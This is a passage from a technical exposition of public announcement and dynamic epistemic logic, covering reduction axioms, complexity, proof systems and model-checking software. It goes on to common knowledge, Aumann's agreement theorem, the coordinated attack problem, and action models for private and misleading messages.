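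The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Technical details of Public Announcement Logic* gives two reasons for keeping the announcement operator even though the translation removes it. Formulas with the operator describe the change directly, whereas their translations describe only the starting situation. They can also be exponentially shorter than their translations.

Lutz (2006), in *Complexity and Succinctness of Public Announcement Logic*, proved the claim about space with a series of formulas, each of which contains the previous one inside an announcement and is longer by a fixed amount. The i-th formula is true only at worlds from which every sequence of i steps is possible, where each step follows an arrow of agent a or agent b. There are 2^i such sequences, and an equivalent formula without announcements has to spell out each one, so by the twentieth stage it has more than a million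 symbols.

This proof concerns models whose relations need not satisfy any of the S5 conditions, and Lutz left the S5 case open. French, van der Hoek, Iliev and Kooi settled it in 2011 for more than three agents.

### Merging two announcements into one

Two successive announcements have the same effect as a single longer one:

[φ!][ψ!]χ ↔ [(φ ∧ [φ!]ψ)!]χ

Announcing φ and then ψ is equivalent to the single announcement "φ is true, and after an announcement of φ, ψ is true". Announcing φ ∧ ψ instead would be wrong, because ψ has to be true in the situation that the announcement of φ creates.

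The muddy children illustrate the difference. The father's statement deletes one of the eight worlds, 000. When no child then steps forward, this amounts to announcing N, that no child knows her state, which deletes three more. Before the father speaks, N is true in every world, so announcing the plain conjunction of his statement and N would delete only 000 and leave seven worlds. The merged announcement requires N to be true after the father's statement, which leaves the correct four.

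### Why substitution fails

In ordinary logic, a law about p still holds if we replace p with any other statement, but this is not true in public announcement logic. The formula [p!]p is valid for a basic fact p, since announcing that there is a dinner does not cancel the dinner. But if we replace p with "there is a dinner and Bob does not know about it", the formula is no longer valid, because Bob learns about the dinner from the announcement.

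Axiom 1 has to be restricted to basic facts for the same reason. If we put q for φ and K_a q for p, the axiom becomes [q!]K_a q ↔ (q → K_a q). As van Ditmarsch's example showed, the left side is a law but the right side is not. Axiom 4 gives the correct right side, q → K_a [q!]q, which concerns what a knows about the effect of the announcement.

A proof that uses the letter p may therefore cover only basic facts, and a modeller who wants to apply the result to "Bob knows the date" has to prove it again. Replacing part of a formula with something provably equivalent is always safe, as in the reduction above inside K_a. Laws that contain no announcements also remain valid under any substitution. *A Uniform Logic of Information Dynamics*, by Holliday, Hoshi and Icard, gives axioms for the formulas that remain valid under every substitution. The merging law is one of these formulas.

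### How hard the problems are

Complexity theory measures how the work of solving a problem grows with the size of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. A problem is in NP if an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and in PSPACE if it can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. The hardest problems in a class are called complete for that class. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete or PSPACE-complete problem.

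| Problem | Cost |
|---|---|
| Is φ true at this world of this model, with all the worlds listed? | polynomial time |
| Is φ satisfiable, with one agent? | NP-complete |
| Is φ satisfiable, with several agents? | PSPACE-complete |

A formula is satisfiable if it is true at some world of some model. An algorithm that decides satisfiability can also decide validity, because φ is valid exactly when ¬φ is not satisfiable.

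The two satisfiability results are due to Lutz, and both match the complexity of the plain logic of knowledge. This is surprising because removing the announcements can make a formula exponentially longer. Reduction axioms 3 and 4 add a new copy of the announced formula each time they are used, and the copies multiply. Lutz instead keeps a list of the announcements made so far. To evaluate K_a ψ, one checks which of the worlds that a could not originally exclude would have survived every announcement on the list. This translation can still become exponentially long if written out in full. But it has no more distinct pieces than the length of the original formula, so Lutz names each piece with a new basic fact and writes it only once. The resulting formula is not equivalent to the original, because it contains the new names, but it is satisfiable exactly when the original is.

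### Announcements repeated without bound

In the muddy children puzzle, the number of times the father must repeat his request depends on how many children are muddy. To cover any number of repetitions in a single formula, Miller and Moss use the operator ⟨φ*⟩ in *The Undecidability of Iterated Modal Relativization* (2005). The formula ⟨φ*⟩ψ means that ψ holds after some finite number of truthful announcements of φ.

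They then prove that repeated announcements of N eventually lead to some child knowing her state, assuming it is common knowledge that the children see one another and that at least one is muddy. In any world with the most clean children among those reachable along the children's links, a muddy child knows that she is muddy, since otherwise she would have a link to a world with one more clean child. N is therefore false in all such worlds, and announcing N removes them. Each announcement lowers the maximum number of clean children, so the process has to end.

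Once this operator is added, no algorithm can decide which formulas are valid, or even list all the valid ones, so no usable set of axioms can be complete. Miller and Moss prove this by encoding a problem about covering an infinite grid with tiles whose edges must match. The encoding uses repeated announcements of "some world is accessible from here", which remove dead ends one layer at a time and so make it possible to count positions on the grid within a formula.

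Every world in an S5 model has a link to itself. That announcement would therefore delete nothing, and the proof does not carry over directly. The result also does not apply to a puzzle with a given finite model, where each announcement either removes a world or changes nothing, so the repetitions soon stop having any effect.

### Systems for finding proofs

The reduction axioms give a complete system, but Lerouvillois and Straßburger (2026) say in *Going Deep Inside Public Announcement Logic* that it is of little use for finding proofs. An axiom system specifies which steps are allowed but not which ones to take, and eliminating the announcements first can make the formula exponentially longer.

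A tableau method instead searches for a counterexample to a formula, which is valid if every attempt to build one ends in a contradiction. *A tableau method for public announcement logics*, by Balbiani, van Ditmarsch and colleagues, gives such a method for several agents. It needs only polynomial space, which is the best possible for a PSPACE-complete problem.

Lerouvillois and Poggiolesi (2025), in *Dynamic Hypersequents for Public Announcement Logic*, represent a model and its updates in a single expression, which they explain as a table. Each row is a world and each column is a stage of the conversation, and a cell is empty if the world did not survive to that stage. Suppose we try to refute [p!]K_a p:

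```
            before the announcement     after it
  world w   p                           not K_a p
  world v   p                           not p
```

For the formula to fail at w, p must be true there before the announcement and K_a p false afterwards. Then p must be false at some other world, v, that remains after the announcement. But v remains only if p was true there beforehand, and the announcement doesn't change basic facts, so p is still true at v. This is a contradiction, so the formula is valid.

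Lerouvillois and Poggiolesi show that proofs in their system never need a cut, a step that uses a lemma absent from the conclusion. A search for a proof can therefore be limited to parts of the formula being proved. They say that no earlier system for public announcements combined this with all the other structural properties they establish.

Lerouvillois and Straßburger avoid the table with the first deep inference system for the logic. The system's rules can rewrite any part of a formula, however deeply nested. Each large step of the hypersequent system becomes several small ones, and cuts are again unnecessary. Both systems cover only one agent so far, so neither can yet handle the muddy children or other puzzles about what people know about each other's knowledge.

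### Software

Proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof, can already handle several agents. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, use the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL in the LogiKEy teaching method. They define the truth clauses of public announcement logic inside a more general logic, so that Isabelle/HOL's existing tools work for it too. Under these definitions, a formula's truth depends on a world and on the set of worlds not yet ruled out, which an announcement shrinks.

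In the wise men puzzle, a king puts a white spot on the forehead of each of three wise men. Each sees the others' spots but not his own. The king announces that at least one spot is white, then asks them in turn whether they know their own colour. The first two say no, and the third says yes. If the third man's spot were black, the second would have known from the first man's answer that his own was white, and would have said yes.

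In Isabelle this becomes one theorem. It states that if the king's statement and the fact that each man sees the others' spots are common knowledge, then after the two denials the third man knows his spot is white. The automatic provers find the proof. The theorem covers every model that satisfies these assumptions, so the proof doesn't depend on a diagram that may contain unintended assumptions. If a conjecture is false, a companion program called Nitpick can look for a countermodel.

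The main difficulty in model checking is the size of the model. Polynomial time is little help when the number of worlds is exponential, and twenty muddy children already require more than a million worlds. Malvin Gattinger's program SMCDEL avoids listing the worlds. The user supplies a set of yes-or-no variables, a formula called the state law that specifies which combinations of values are possible, and the variables each agent can observe. An agent cannot distinguish two states if every variable it observes has the same value in both.

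With three children, the father's announcement turns the state law into m_a ∨ m_b ∨ m_c. Child a knows that she is muddy if this law implies m_a for both values of m_a, the one variable she cannot see. This holds exactly when b and c are clean, and the program finds this without enumerating the worlds. It stores such formulas as binary decision diagrams, which are networks of yes-or-no tests. *Exploiting Asymmetry in Logic Puzzles* (2023) explains that these diagrams can omit any variable that makes no difference, which suits puzzles where each child cannot see one forehead.

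Model checking remains hard in the worst case even with the compact description. In *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking*, Behnke, Gattinger and colleagues (2025) prove that model checking on these structures is PSPACE-complete, even for formulas without announcements. The input is so short that checking every state it describes can take time exponential in its length. In benchmarks the method still outperforms ordinary models. Behnke and colleagues advise modellers to write the compact description directly, since building the full model first would use up the memory they hope to save.

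Gattinger's *SMCDEL* includes the three muddy children as an example. The program confirms that after the father's statement and two rounds in which no child knows whether they are muddy, it is common knowledge that all three are. It also finds two states in which, after the father's statement alone, Alice would know whether she is muddy. In one, only Alice is muddy. In the other, nobody is, so the father's statement would be false and the claim holds vacuously. The ready-made program accepts only S5 models and public announcements, and users have to write other kinds of update in the programming language Haskell.

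## Checking whether an announcement produces common knowledge

The four reduction axioms cover what each agent knows after an announcement, but not what is common knowledge among them. Truthfully announcing a basic fact p to everyone makes p common knowledge, but not every truthful announcement becomes common knowledge. Announcing p deletes every world where p is false, so every path through the remaining worlds ends at a world where p is true, whichever agents' links it follows. The formula [p!]C p is therefore valid.

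The argument has a gap when the announced formula φ is about knowledge. φ was true at each remaining world before the announcement, but deleting worlds changes what the agents know, which may make φ false. Logicians call φ successful if this never happens, that is, if [φ!]φ is valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general theorem that if φ is successful, then [φ!]C φ is also valid. The proof is that φ was true beforehand at every world that survives the announcement and, since φ is successful, is still true there. Every path in the reduced model therefore ends at a world where φ is true, so C φ holds.

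The converse also holds for knowledge, because whatever is common knowledge is true. A formula that always becomes common knowledge when announced is therefore always still true afterwards. To check a single case, a modeller only needs to evaluate φ again at every remaining world reachable from the actual one.

### A truth that its own announcement destroys

The standard example of an unsuccessful formula is the Moore sentence p ∧ ¬K_a p, "p is true and a does not know it". In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, somebody tells you that you don't know that they play the cello, implying that they do. Before the remark, you cannot tell apart two worlds, one where they play the cello and one where they don't.

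| | p | K_a p | p ∧ ¬K_a p |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1, before | true | false | true |
| w2, before | false | false | false |
| w1, after | true | true | false |

The announcement removes w2. In the remaining world you know about the cello, so the announced sentence is now false. The announcement was still informative, because it made p common knowledge.

The result does not depend on this small model. After an announcement of the Moore sentence, only worlds where p is true remain, so a knows p at all of them and the sentence is false at all of them. *Common Knowledge and Common Belief* (van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and Verbrugge, 2009) points out that a speaker can therefore say the sentence truthfully once but cannot truthfully repeat it. G. E. Moore's original example was odder because it concerned the speaker's own belief: "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did."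 Nobody can sincerely say that even once, but a speaker can sensibly tell someone else a fact that person doesn't yet know, and add that they don't know it.

Agent a cannot come to know the Moore sentence in any other way either. If the agent knew it, the agent would know p and also know that they do not know p. Knowledge implies truth, so the agent would not know p, a contradiction. This is the core of Fitch's paradox. If every truth could be known, there could be no truth p that nobody knows, because "p is true and nobody knows it" would be a truth that cannot be known. Johan van Benthem suggested reading "knowable" as "known after some announcement". On that reading, the agent can always find out whether p is true, since somebody can announce p or ¬p, whichever holds. The Moore sentence remains unknowable, so the claim that every truth is knowable is false.

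Some statements make themselves false for a different reason. A traveller who has just landed at Schiphol says that she has never made a statement in Amsterdam, which was true until she said it. Her speaking changes a basic fact, and public announcement logic does not allow for such changes.

### Recognising successful formulas by their form

Van Ditmarsch and Kooi (2006) identified a large class of formulas that are safe to announce. The preserved formulas are those that one can build by these rules:

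- p and ¬p are preserved, for any basic fact p.
- If φ and ψ are preserved, so are φ ∧ ψ, φ ∨ ψ, K_a φ and C φ.
- If φ and ψ are preserved, so is [¬φ!]ψ.

Every preserved formula is successful, because deleting worlds cannot make it false. K_a φ, for instance, is a claim about all the worlds that a cannot exclude, and having fewer such worlds cannot make it false. The last rule contains a ¬ for a similar reason. If φ stays true when worlds are deleted, then ¬φ cannot become true at a world where it was false. Announcing ¬φ in a smaller model therefore leaves a smaller model, and ψ stays true there.

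The rules leave out ¬K_a φ. An agent who doesn't know p considers at least one world possible where p is false, and an announcement may remove all such worlds. The father's statement to the muddy children contains only basic facts and "or", so it is preserved and becomes common knowledge. The statement N, that no child knows her own state, is not preserved, since its last truthful announcement makes it false.

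Some successful formulas are not preserved. In S5 models, ¬K_a p is one example. If a does not know p at w, then a cannot exclude some world v where p is false. She does not know p at v either, so v remains in the model after the announcement and she still does not know p at w. Both p and ¬K_a p are therefore successful, but their conjunction is the Moore sentence, which is unsuccessful, so a modeller cannot check a long statement by checking its parts.

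For a single agent, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Holliday and Icard (2010) completely characterised the successful formulas by their form, for both S5 knowledge and KD45 belief. Their definition requires φ to stay true only if the agent considered φ possible before the announcement, which matters only for belief. Saraf and Sourabh (2012) extended part of the analysis to several agents. In the general case, one has to test whether [φ!]φ is valid, using the methods of the last section.

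### Why common knowledge needs a new operator

Testing whether some other statement ψ becomes common knowledge after φ is announced is harder. The formula [φ!]C ψ is not equivalent to φ → C [φ!]ψ, as a model with three worlds shows, so common knowledge has no reduction law of the same shape as axiom 4.

```
  w: p, q  ----Ann----  v: not p, q  ----Bob----  u: p, not q
```

Suppose w is the actual world and somebody announces p. This deletes v and leaves w with no link to another world, so q is common knowledge at w. The proposed equivalent is nevertheless false at w, because the operator C follows the path from w to u through v, which the announcement has not yet removed. At u, p is true and q is false, so [p!]q is false there.

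Baltag, Moss and Solecki proved that even a language with both K and C has no announcement-free formula equivalent to [p!]C q. Intuitively, the truth of a formula without C depends only on worlds within as many steps as the formula has nested K's. C covers worlds any number of steps away, but it cannot be restricted to paths through worlds where p is true.

Van Benthem, van Eijck and Kooi (2006) therefore used an operator that can. Relativised common knowledge, written C(ψ | φ), means that ψ is true at the end of every path that stays within the worlds where φ is true. (A path may have no steps at all, so ψ must be true at the starting world too.) With this operator there is a reduction law again:

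[φ!]C ψ ↔ C([φ!]ψ | φ)

In the three-world model, no path from w can go through v, because p is false there. The right-hand side is then a claim about w alone, where it is true. To eliminate announcements completely, the language also needs a law for the new operator itself:

[φ!]C(ψ | χ) ↔ C([φ!]ψ | φ ∧ [φ!]χ)

A path that stays within χ-worlds after the announcement is a path through worlds where φ is true beforehand and χ is true afterwards.

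The announcement operator in front of ψ is needed. For example, C(K_a p | p) is false at a p-world where a does not yet know p, because relativising restricts the paths but doesn't change a's information. [p!]C K_a p, however, is valid, because a learns p from the announcement. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues explain relativised common knowledge through propositional dynamic logic, a formalism for reasoning about computer programs. "Check that φ is true, then follow Ann's or Bob's link, and repeat any number of times" is a small program, and ψ is relativised common knowledge if it holds at every world where the program can stop.

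One can also keep ordinary common knowledge and do without a reduction. The complete axiom system for announcements and common knowledge has a special rule for this. To show that χ guarantees [φ!]C ψ, one proves two things:

1. If χ is true, then ψ is true after an announcement of φ.
2. If χ and φ are both true, then everyone knows χ.

The second condition ensures that if χ holds at a world where φ is true, it also holds at that world's neighbours. Since χ holds at the starting world, it holds at every world on each path that survives the announcement. The first condition then ensures that ψ holds at each of these worlds afterwards. If χ is a tautology, the second condition is trivial, and the rule turns a proof of [φ!]φ into a proof of [φ!]C φ. This is the theorem about successful formulas, stated as a proof step.

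Common knowledge makes the satisfiability problem harder. For several S5 agents with public announcements, the problem is PSPACE-complete without common knowledge. Lutz proved that adding ordinary or relativised common knowledge makes it EXPTIME-complete. EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in time exponential in the length of the input, and no EXPTIME-complete problem can be solved in polynomial time. Evaluating a formula in a given model still takes only polynomial time.

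### Agreeing about probabilities

Common knowledge limits how agents can disagree when they tell each other how likely they think an event is. In an S5 model, a common prior gives each world a probability that is the same for every agent. An agent's probability for an event is then the share of its current cell that the event takes up, weighted by the prior. Aumann (1976, *Agreeing to Disagree*) proved that if two agents with a common prior have common knowledge of their probabilities for an event, those probabilities are equal, even if the agents have different information.

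Aumann defines common knowledge by merging the two agents' partitions into the finest partition that keeps every cell of either agent whole. The merged cell around the actual world contains exactly the worlds that some path reaches, so this definition agrees with the one used so far. *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (Aaronson 2015) proves the agreement theorem in a few lines. The merged cell, S, is made up of whole cells of Ann's. If her probability for an event is common knowledge, it is the same number r in all of these cells, so the event takes up a fraction r of each and therefore of S. By the same reasoning, the event takes up a fraction s of S, where s is Bob's probability, so r = s.

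Van Ditmarsch and colleagues also use an informal betting argument to explain why a known disagreement is irrational. Suppose one person gives a candidate a probability of 1/4, another gives 1/2, and each takes bets at the matching odds. An outsider can bet $1,000 on the candidate with the first person, at three to one, and $2,000 against the candidate with the second, at even odds. The outsider then gains $1,000 whoever wins. This argument is weaker than Aumann's proof because the two people are certain to lose money only when their results are combined, and each may still think their own bet is fair.

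In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) studied how probabilities could become common knowledge through a dialogue in which two agents take turns stating their current probability for an event, without giving reasons. Each statement works as a public announcement that deletes the worlds where the speaker would have named a different number.

Suppose there are nine equally likely worlds, numbered 1 to 9, and the event is {3, 4}. Ann's cells are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}, and Bob's are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}. The actual world is 1.

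| Speaker | What the speaker would say in each cell | Says | Worlds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1/3 in {1, 2, 3}, 1/3 in {4, 5, 6}, 0 in {7, 8, 9} | 1/3 | 1 to 6 |
| Bob | 1/2 in {1, 2, 3, 4}, 0 in {5, 6} | 1/2 | 1 to 4 |
| Ann | 1/3 in {1, 2, 3}, 1 in {4} | 1/3 | 1 to 3 |
| Bob | 1/3 in {1, 2, 3} | 1/3 | 1 to 3 |

After Bob's first statement, it is common knowledge that his probability is 1/2. Ann's probability is not yet common knowledge, because Bob cannot exclude world 4, where she would be certain of the event. When she repeats "1/3", her announcement this time rules out world 4, and Bob changes his probability to 1/3. His earlier statement was successful in this model, because it was still true just after he made it, but it was not preserved, because Ann's next announcement made it false.

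With finitely many worlds, every such dialogue ends in agreement. Each statement either deletes at least one world or leaves the model unchanged, and only finitely many statements can delete worlds. Once two statements in a row delete nothing, each agent's probability is the same in all the remaining worlds. Both probabilities are then common knowledge, and by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

Agents can agree without having shared all their information. Suppose Ann and Bob again hold a red or a white card each, with all four combinations equally likely, and they announce the probability that their cards match. Both say 1/2 whatever they hold, so neither learns anything, although showing each other their cards would tell them whether the cards match. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare. If red cards were slightly more common than white ones, Ann's number would depend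 on her card and would reveal it.

The path to agreement can look unreasonable. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis constructed dialogues in which the two agents repeat the same conflicting numbers for any number of rounds and then suddenly agree. Four decades later, in *Rational Dialogues* (2023), they proved that any finite sequence of stated probabilities could begin a rational dialogue, except that if one agent states 0 or 1, the other must agree at once. For example, two rational agents might both say 1/4 twice and then both say 3/4. An observer with only the transcript can therefore almost never show that the speakers were irrational.

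The common prior is the assumption critics most often reject. Two agents who start from different priors can disagree forever, even with full common knowledge of each other's opinions. In response, Aaronson cites an argument by Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson that a rational agent's prior should allow for the possibility of having been the other person. This is a claim about what priors should be like, and the logic does not enforce it. The theorem also requires common knowledge that the agents are honest and rational. Under all these assumptions, nobody could predict in which direction a friend would next disagree with them, and Aaronson remarks that hardly any real disagreement has looked like that.

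### Messages that may not arrive

In all these results, everyone hears each statement and sees that the others hear it. The coordinated attack problem lacks that guarantee. Two army divisions are camped on separate hilltops with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack together, but either division will lose if it attacks alone. They have not agreed on a plan, and neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, who normally needs an hour to cross but may get lost or be captured. On this night, the messenger gets through every time.

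Suppose General A proposes an attack at dawn, and each general confirms every message that arrives. The possible worlds then form a chain.

```
  x ----B---- w0 ----A---- w1 ----B---- w2 ----A---- w3 ...

  x    A has no plan and sends nothing
  w0   A sends the proposal, but it is lost
  w1   B receives the proposal, but his confirmation is lost
  w2   A receives the confirmation, but A's reply is lost
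  w3   B receives the reply, but his next confirmation is lost
```

A sender who gets no reply cannot tell whether the last message or the reply to it was lost. Let m be the proposition that A proposes an attack, where m is false only at x.

| | w0 | w1 | w2 | w3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K_B m | false | true | true | true |
| K_A K_B m | false | false | true | true |
| K_B K_A K_B m | false | false | false | true |

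Each delivery adds one level of knowledge, but the next level is always missing because a path leads from any world in the chain back to x. The proposal therefore never becomes common knowledge, however many confirmations arrive. Resending each message until an answer comes, as some computer networks do, makes delivery more likely but leaves the chain in place.

Halpern and Moses show in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* that no cleverer scheme would work. Suppose a scheme guaranteed a joint attack after some number of deliveries, and take the smallest such number. It cannot be zero, because B would then not know of the plan. The general who sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. The scheme never lets one general attack alone, so the other must attack even if that message is lost. The last message was therefore unnecessary and a smaller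 number would have been enough, which contradicts the choice of the smallest number.

Halpern and Moses also explain the failure in terms of knowledge. If the scheme is correct, then B attacks whenever A does, and A knows this because A knows the scheme. The same is true of B, so whenever both attack, both know that both are attacking. Because this holds in every situation the scheme can produce, both also know that they both know it, and so on through every level, which makes the attack common knowledge. But Halpern and Moses prove that where messages can always fail, the only facts that become common knowledge are those that would have become so even if no message had been delivered. With a shared clock, it can become common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock, but an attack that depends on a message cannot become common knowledge. The muddy children, by contrast, need only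 as many levels of knowledge as there are muddy foreheads.

Guaranteed delivery is still not enough for common knowledge if the timing is uncertain. In *Common Knowledge, Regained*, Gonczarowski and Moses (2023) describe a message that takes either one or two seconds to arrive, where the receiver does not know when it was sent. Two seconds after sending it, the sender knows that it has arrived. But if it has only just arrived, the receiver thinks it may have been sent one second ago, in which case the sender would not yet be sure of its arrival. After another second, the sender can rule out that doubt, but a similar doubt remains at the next level of knowledge about each other's knowledge.

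Agents can gain common knowledge only simultaneously. If φ is common knowledge, every member of the group knows that it is, so it must become common knowledge for all of them at the same moment. A public announcement in the logic meets this condition automatically, because the update replaces everybody's model in a single step.

### Whether anyone has exact common knowledge, or needs it

Taken literally, these results imply that common knowledge is very rare. Nothing that people say in a video meeting becomes common knowledge, because the delay on the line varies. The same applies to two people who shake hands on a deal, because they perceive the handshake at slightly different moments. Inattention has the same effect as delay. If Ann thinks it barely possible that Bob was daydreaming, her link to a world where he was may begin a path to one where the announcement never reached him. A sceptic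 can conclude that exact common knowledge never occurs outside a model, and that people who coordinate successfully, for example to meet for dinner, must be relying on something else.

A public event gives people common knowledge through a single experience, because the event includes everyone's awareness of it. This is one reply to the problem, noted in *Common knowledge revisited*, that common knowledge can seem to require each person to learn infinitely many separate facts. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give the example of a bank cashier who makes sure that the customer is watching and counts out forty hundred-dollar notes one by one. Someone who instead hands a friend the same sum in a closed envelope has no good answer if the friend later reports finding thirty-five notes. Separate private signals can also produce common knowledge, provided it is already common knowledge that whenever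 one person receives the signal, so does the other.

This explains why people take the trouble to do things in front of one another, but it does not remove the problem of timing. Gonczarowski and Moses address that problem by redefining common knowledge in terms of what each agent knows when a particular event happens to that agent. For example, the sender knows when sending a message that the receiver will know, when receiving it, that the sender knew when sending it, and so on. The two events can be hours apart. A note sent by carrier pigeon becomes common knowledge in this sense, provided that pigeons always arrive. When knowledge does not change over time, the new definition coincides with the old one, and Gonczarowski and Moses prove a version of Aumann's theorem for it. The new definition does not solve the two generals problem, because the generals' messenger may never arrive.

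The more promising objection is that the generals do not need certainty. Suppose a joint attack is worth 1 to each general, holding back 0, and attacking alone −2, and that one message in a hundred is lost. A sends a single proposal and attacks. B attacks if the proposal arrives, without sending a confirmation. A's expected gain is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97, and B takes no risk once the message has arrived. Neither would do better by acting differently. This is consistent with Halpern and Moses, whose generals refuse any risk of attacking alone, but it suggests that most such generals hold back because of that refusal rather than because they lack common knowledge.

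The economist Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game (1989) complicates this answer. Two players' computers automatically confirm every message, and confirm the confirmations, until one is lost. The chain of worlds and the payoffs are the same as before. In world x, A has no reason to attack, so he holds back. If B has received nothing, x is much more likely than his other possible world, so he holds back too. If A has sent the proposal and heard nothing, either the proposal was lost, which has probability 0.01, or it arrived and the confirmation was lost, which has probability 0.99 × 0.01. The first is slightly more likely, and in that case B holds back. A's expected gain from attacking is therefore at most about 0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 2, which is negative, so A holds back as well. The same reasoning applies to B after he receives one message, and then to each later step in the chain. Even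 after dozens of confirmations, the players therefore act as though nobody had sent anything, although they would coordinate 99 times in 100 with a single unconfirmed message.

Some theorists take the game as evidence that full common knowledge matters and that no finite number of levels can replace it. Others find it absurd that read receipts should stop rational people from meeting, and blame the theory of rationality. The argument works only if the loss from attacking alone is at least about as large as the gain from success, and each player expects the other to follow the reasoning to the end. It doesn't apply to people who treat "five or more confirmations" as a single case.

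Common p-belief, a concept due to Dov Monderer and Dov Samet (1989), accounts for both results. Here p is a number, not a basic fact. An event is common p-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least p, everyone gives a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on. In the single-message scheme, whenever the message arrives, B is certain that it did and A gives its arrival a probability of 0.99. The statement "everyone gives the arrival at least 0.99" is therefore true whenever the message arrives, so A and B also give that statement at least 0.99. The same step applies at every later level, so the probability never falls below 0.99. With these payoffs, a general should attack if the other is at least 2/3 likely to do so, so common 0.99-belief is more than enough.

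In the mail game, the doubt builds up. For any p above about one half, both players give m probability at least p from w1 onwards. But at w1, A thinks it slightly more likely that the actual world is w0, so the second level holds only from w2 onwards, the third only from w3, and so on. Every world fails at some level, as it did for knowledge. Coordination at ordinary stakes therefore requires something weaker than common knowledge, which one reasonably reliable message can provide but a long series of confirmations does not.

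## Modelling private and partly hidden messages

With whispers, letters and e-mails, unlike public announcements, only some agents learn the content. The others learn nothing, or learn only that a message was sent. The 1998 framework of Baltag, Moss and Solecki covers these cases.

### Why deleting worlds is not enough

Baltag and colleagues tell two stories about a coin that lies heads up in a closed box. Amina is in the room with the box, and her friend Bao is arriving. Neither knows which side is up. In the first story, the door is open, and somebody tells Bao which side is up. Amina realises that he now knows. In the second, the door is shut, and somebody outside tells Bao that the coin lies heads up. When he walks in, Amina assumes he knows no more than she does.

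Both stories can start from the same model, where p stands for "the coin lies heads up".

```
  w1: p (actual)  ----Amina, Bao----  w2: not p
```

Deleting w2 would inform Amina as well as Bao. For the open door, a modeller could keep both worlds and erase only Bao's link, so that he can tell heads from tails and she cannot. This does not work for the shut door, because Amina would then know that Bao knows which side is up. She must still believe that he cannot tell, which requires a heads world where he cannot, separate from the actual heads world where he can. The starting model has only one heads world, so the update must create another. Baltag and colleagues invite readers to find the right model by hand, and warn that this is not straightforward.

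### Action models and the product update

Amina can be unsure or mistaken about what is happening outside the door, just as she can about the coin. An action model represents this in the same way as an epistemic model represents uncertainty about the facts. It has three parts:

- a finite, non-empty set of events that might be taking place;
- a relation R_a for each agent a, with an arrow from event e to event f if a considers f possible while e is happening;
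- a precondition pre(e) for each event e, which is a formula that must be true for e to happen.

The modeller also marks one event as the actual one. The precondition is also the content of the message, because anyone who knows that e has happened can conclude that pre(e) was true. An event that conveys nothing has the precondition ⊤, which is true everywhere.

The product update combines the two models:

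1. Pair each world w with each event e whose precondition is true at w. The pair (w, e) is a world of the new model.
2. Draw an arrow for agent a from (w, e) to (v, f) exactly if a had an arrow from w to v and has one from e to f.
3. Give (w, e) the same basic facts as w.
4. Mark the pair of the actual world and the actual event as the new actual world.

Under step 2, an agent considers a pair possible only if the pair is consistent with both the agent's earlier information and their view of the event.

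### Four ways to tell Bao about the coin

The table gives an action model for each of four messages. The actual event comes first in each.

| Message | Event | Precondition | Bao considers possible | Amina considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | e: both hear "heads" | p | e | e |
| Semi-private | e: Bao hears "heads" | p | e | e, f |
| | f: Bao hears "tails" | ¬p | f | e, f |
| Private | e: Bao hears "heads" | p | e | f |
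| | f: nothing happens | ⊤ | f | f |
| Misleading | g: Bao hears "heads" | p | g | e |
| | e: Bao hears "tails" | ¬p | e | f |
| | f: nothing happens | ⊤ | f | f |

If the announcement is public, the only pair is (w1, e), because the precondition p is false at w2. One world remains, so it is common knowledge that the coin lies heads up. Every public announcement is an action model with a single event, and its product update has the same effect as deleting worlds.

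**Semi-private.** This is the story with the open door. Event e pairs only with w1 and f only with w2, which leaves two worlds.

```
  (w1,e): p  ----Amina----  (w2,f): not p
```

Bao knows that the coin lies heads up. Amina does not, but it is common knowledge between them that Bao knows which side is up.

The private case is the story with the shut door. Event e pairs only with w1, but event f pairs with both worlds, so the updated model has three worlds, one for each pair.

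```
  (w1,e): p  --Amina-->  [ (w1,f): p  ----Amina, Bao----  (w2,f): not p ]
```

Amina's arrows from the actual world, (w1, e), lead to both worlds in the brackets, while Bao's only arrow leads back to (w1, e). The bracketed part is a copy of the starting model, so Amina believes that nothing has changed. She wrongly believes that Bao cannot tell heads from tails, and that it is common knowledge that neither of them can. Bao knows that the coin lies heads up and that Amina believes all this. Baltag and colleagues give the same three-world model for this story.

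**Misleading.** Suppose Bao privately learns "heads", while Amina comes to believe that he has privately learned "tails", perhaps because she intercepted a decoy. Events g and e each pair with one world and f pairs with two, which makes four worlds.

```
  (w1,g): p  --Amina-->  (w2,e): not p  --Amina-->
                     [ (w1,f): p  ----Amina, Bao----  (w2,f): not p ]
```

Bao again knows that the coin lies heads up. Amina believes that it lies tails up, that Bao knows this, and that Bao thinks Amina has learned nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that all three beliefs are false in this action model. In particular, Bao knows that Amina has fallen for the decoy. No event in the model has a false precondition, so the deception consists entirely of Amina's arrow from g to e. Modelling a lie as a separate event requires additional formal tools.

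In the Encyclopedia's model, however, Amina believes "tails" at (w1, g), and the only world she considers possible there is (w2, e), where she has no opinion about the coin. She therefore believes "tails" and also believes that she has no opinion, which breaks law 4 for belief. This happens because her arrows lead from g to e and from e to f, but not from g to f. Adding an event h fixes the problem. In h, Bao hears "tails" and Amina secretly notices, but Bao thinks she has not noticed. Amina's arrows from g and h now both lead to h, and Bao's arrow from h leads to e. The product then has five worlds, and Amina's beliefs about her own beliefs are correct.

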